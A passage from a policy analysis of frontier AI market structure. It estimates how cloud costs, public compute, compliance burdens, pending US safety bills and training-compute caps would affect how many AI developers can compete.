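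Interoperability lets customers change models without rewriting their software. That helps a newcomer find customers, but it also makes price wars more likely and leaves developers less money for training. It could therefore give application makers more choice for a while but reduce the number of companies at the frontier.

Cloud companies often charge customers for moving data out. At a typical list price of about $0.05 per gigabyte, moving 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) costs $500,000. That is a significant expense for a small company, but only 0.05 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run. Frontier developers are constrained much more by their contracts. Anthropic owes three cloud companies $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. A law that let it leave these contracts early would give it more freedom to switch providers, but lenders would then be less willing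 to finance data centres on the basis of such commitments.

Governments could buy enough AI to support a follower, but hardly enough to support a leader. The research compute behind one $10 billion run a year costs $43 billion to $100 billion. If a developer kept half of its government revenue after the cost of serving those customers, governments would have to buy $86 billion to $200 billion of AI a year to cover that compute. For one $1 billion run a year, they would have to buy $9 billion to $20 billion, which a group of large European countries might manage. Silicon Continent's *The Smart Second Mover, Part II* proposes using Europe's purchasing power instead to build up companies that help others use AI.

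Conditions on public spending affect training only where a government pays for much of the computing. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that European industrial policy should at least avoid funnelling money to companies that already dominate the market. The EU could do this by reserving one of its planned gigafactories for developers not backed by a hyperscaler. A site costing roughly $5 billion would help Mistral but probably wouldn't do much to threaten OpenAI.

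Two proposals in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* address frontier training more directly. A single EU capital market would make it easier to raise large sums, and special zones with faster permits would let companies build sooner. Saving a year on permits would help a developer a great deal, because the cost of the largest training run at least doubles in that time.

### Public computers for researchers

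Several governments provide computers for universities and small companies. The largest are impressive scientific machines but small by frontier standards. The table compares two of them with Colossus 2, which has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips. Each Nvidia chip in the public computers does about as much arithmetic as one H100.

| Public computer | AI chips | Approximate cost | Compared with Colossus 2 |
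|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | $300 million | 0.5% |
| Jupiter, Germany | about 24,000 | $580 million | 2% |

If Jupiter's chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed for 90 days, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. So this public computer could in principle handle a training run as large as a leading one from 2025. But many research projects share it, and it would have no capacity left for the experiments that come before a run.

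In 2023 a US federal task force proposed a larger programme, the National AI Research Resource, with $2.6 billion in funding over six years. Researchers across the country would share about $430 million a year, which is 4 percent of the cost of a $10 billion training run.

Public computing programmes can also support independent research. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that universities need enough computing to test companies' claims and develop alternatives without depending on the firms they study. People trained on public computers may later found companies, but those companies would still need private money to reach the frontier.

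### Do safety rules entrench large companies?

Critics of AI regulation argue that it protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and safety staff over billions of dollars of sales, while a newcomer has to pay for these before it has any sales. Ferguson warned that a hasty response would "further entrench Big Tech incumbents".

How much this matters depends on what the rules cost. Suppose a developer employs 60 people on compliance at $500,000 each, pays $5 million for an annual audit and spends $15 million on continuous outside assessment. The total is $50 million a year. These are only assumptions, so the table also shows a cheaper case and a more expensive one.

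| Yearly compliance cost | Share of a $1 billion run | Share of a $10 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 2% | 0.2% |
| $50 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 10% | 1% |

The burden is a small part of what either developer spends, though critics are right that it is proportionally ten times heavier for the smaller run. The research compute behind a $1 billion run costs $4.3 billion to $10 billion a year, so $50 million would add about 1 percent at most.

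That is far too little to change the result of the √(*S*/*F*) formula. A $1 trillion market has room for six developers if each has fixed costs of $25 billion a year. Compliance would have to add another $2.8 billion a year to each developer's costs to force the sixth out.

Lawmakers can also exempt small developers. The July 2026 version of Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, has three tiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Revenue and spending are measured over the previous 36 months, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier before it.

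| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Pay a licensed outside organisation for continuous assessment |

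A company like Safe Superintelligence, which had no product when it raised $2 billion, would stay in the first tier even if it spent all the money on training. A newcomer would reach the most expensive tier only once it had several billion dollars of revenue. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP gets cheaper every year, so the compute threshold alone would protect small developers less and less, but the bill would let officials raise the threshold.

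Some of these costs are already unavoidable. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

The leading developers' lobbying gives mixed evidence. OpenAI called for the licensing of frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which fits the critics' suspicion that large developers want strict rules to keep out competitors. But much of the industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill, even though it covered only a very narrow class of advanced models. The governor vetoed the bill, and the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* uses the industry's opposition to question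 its sincerity about regulation. More recently, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and good for Anthropic's own business. If these companies expected strict rules to keep out competitors, they would presumably have lobbied for them more consistently.

### The bills before Congress

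Three bills pending in December 2026 could cost developers much more than paperwork does. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let states pass stronger laws. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintentional harm their models do to others, and allow limits on the pace of development.

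Requiring approval before release would hurt a newcomer mainly through delay. A developer that spends $5 billion a year on research compute would spend about $830 million during a two-month wait. For a newcomer that has raised $2 billion, that is over 40 percent of its money, and it has no earlier model to sell while it waits. An established developer may lose more in total, but it can keep selling its current model, and its rivals have to wait for approval too.

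An order to stop work on a model could be worse. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last 45 days and a final one another 90, and orders could be renewed. A newcomer that had to keep paying for its computing would spend $1.85 billion over those 135 days. Regulators would use this power only in an emergency, but it might still worry investors considering a company with one product.

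Liability need not favour large companies in the same way. Most claims would rise with the number of people using a model, so developers would treat them as part of the cost of serving customers, which doesn't affect how many developers survive in the √(*S*/*F*) formula. A rare, very large claim could hurt a small company more. A $1 billion judgment would take half the money of a start-up that had raised $2 billion, but only 0.4 percent of Anthropic's $250 billion. But a small company can go bankrupt and leave the rest of a claim unpaid, so it might worry less about enormous damages than a rich one would. It would lose that advantage if the law required insurance.

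The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Those inputs could presumably include training compute. The idea has some support inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

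The bill has backers from both parties, though only one of them is a Republican. Its sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in late November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in mid-2027, they would start around the beginning of 2029, by which time developers would already have ordered much of the hardware for their 2030 runs.

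### What a cap on training runs would do

The table gives a rough idea of how much money a cap could save. It uses Matsuoka's projection for the case where memory prices recover, which starts from a $1.5 billion run in 2026. It keeps his falling cost per operation and changes only the growth in compute. Limiting that growth would make a run cost much less by 2030.

| Yearly growth allowed in the largest run's compute | Cost of that run in 2030 |
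|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion |
| 1.33-fold | $1.5 billion |
| 2-fold | $7.6 billion |
| 2.5-fold, as Matsuoka projects | $18 billion |

If training runs were not allowed to grow, many more organisations could pay for the largest one permitted. Mistral, Reflection and Thinking Machines each raised enough in 2025 to pay for such a run and have more than $1 billion left for experiments.

The effect on the number of developers would be smaller if the leaders spent the savings on something else, such as more experiments, better data or more post-training. The next table assumes that the final run takes 23 percent of research compute, the top of Denain and Wu's range, and applies the √(*S*/*F*) formula to a market of $1 trillion. Capped models would be less capable, so customers might also spend less on them. The last column therefore assumes a market half that size.

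| What leaders do with the savings | Yearly research compute | Developers, $1 trillion market | Developers, $500 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | $2 billion | 22 | 15 |
| Spend half on other research | $41 billion | 4 | 3 |
| Spend all on other research | $80 billion | 3 | 2 |

The first row is too optimistic because it leaves out salaries, which would be a large part of a small budget. It also assumes that leading developers would stop competing on quality. In Sutton's account, they would find other ways to spend money on better models, so the second and third rows are more realistic. A cap on each training run would therefore add only about one developer, unless it also covered experiments and post-training. A cap on all research compute would add many more, but regulators would have to monitor everything a developer did with its chips.

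The form of the limit also affects whether smaller developers can catch up. Under a fixed cap, a follower whose training runs are a tenth the size of the leaders' could catch up in two and a half years by growing them 2.5-fold a year. If the law instead allowed every company to double the size of its runs each year, the follower's runs would still be a tenth the size of the leaders' in 2030. The wording of the SAFE AI Act would permit this second kind of limit, which could keep the current leaders ahead. Regulators could avoid that by applying the limit only to the largest developers.

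A US-only cap would also leave foreign developers free to train larger models. Chinese developers could benefit most, but they would need far more chips than they can get now.
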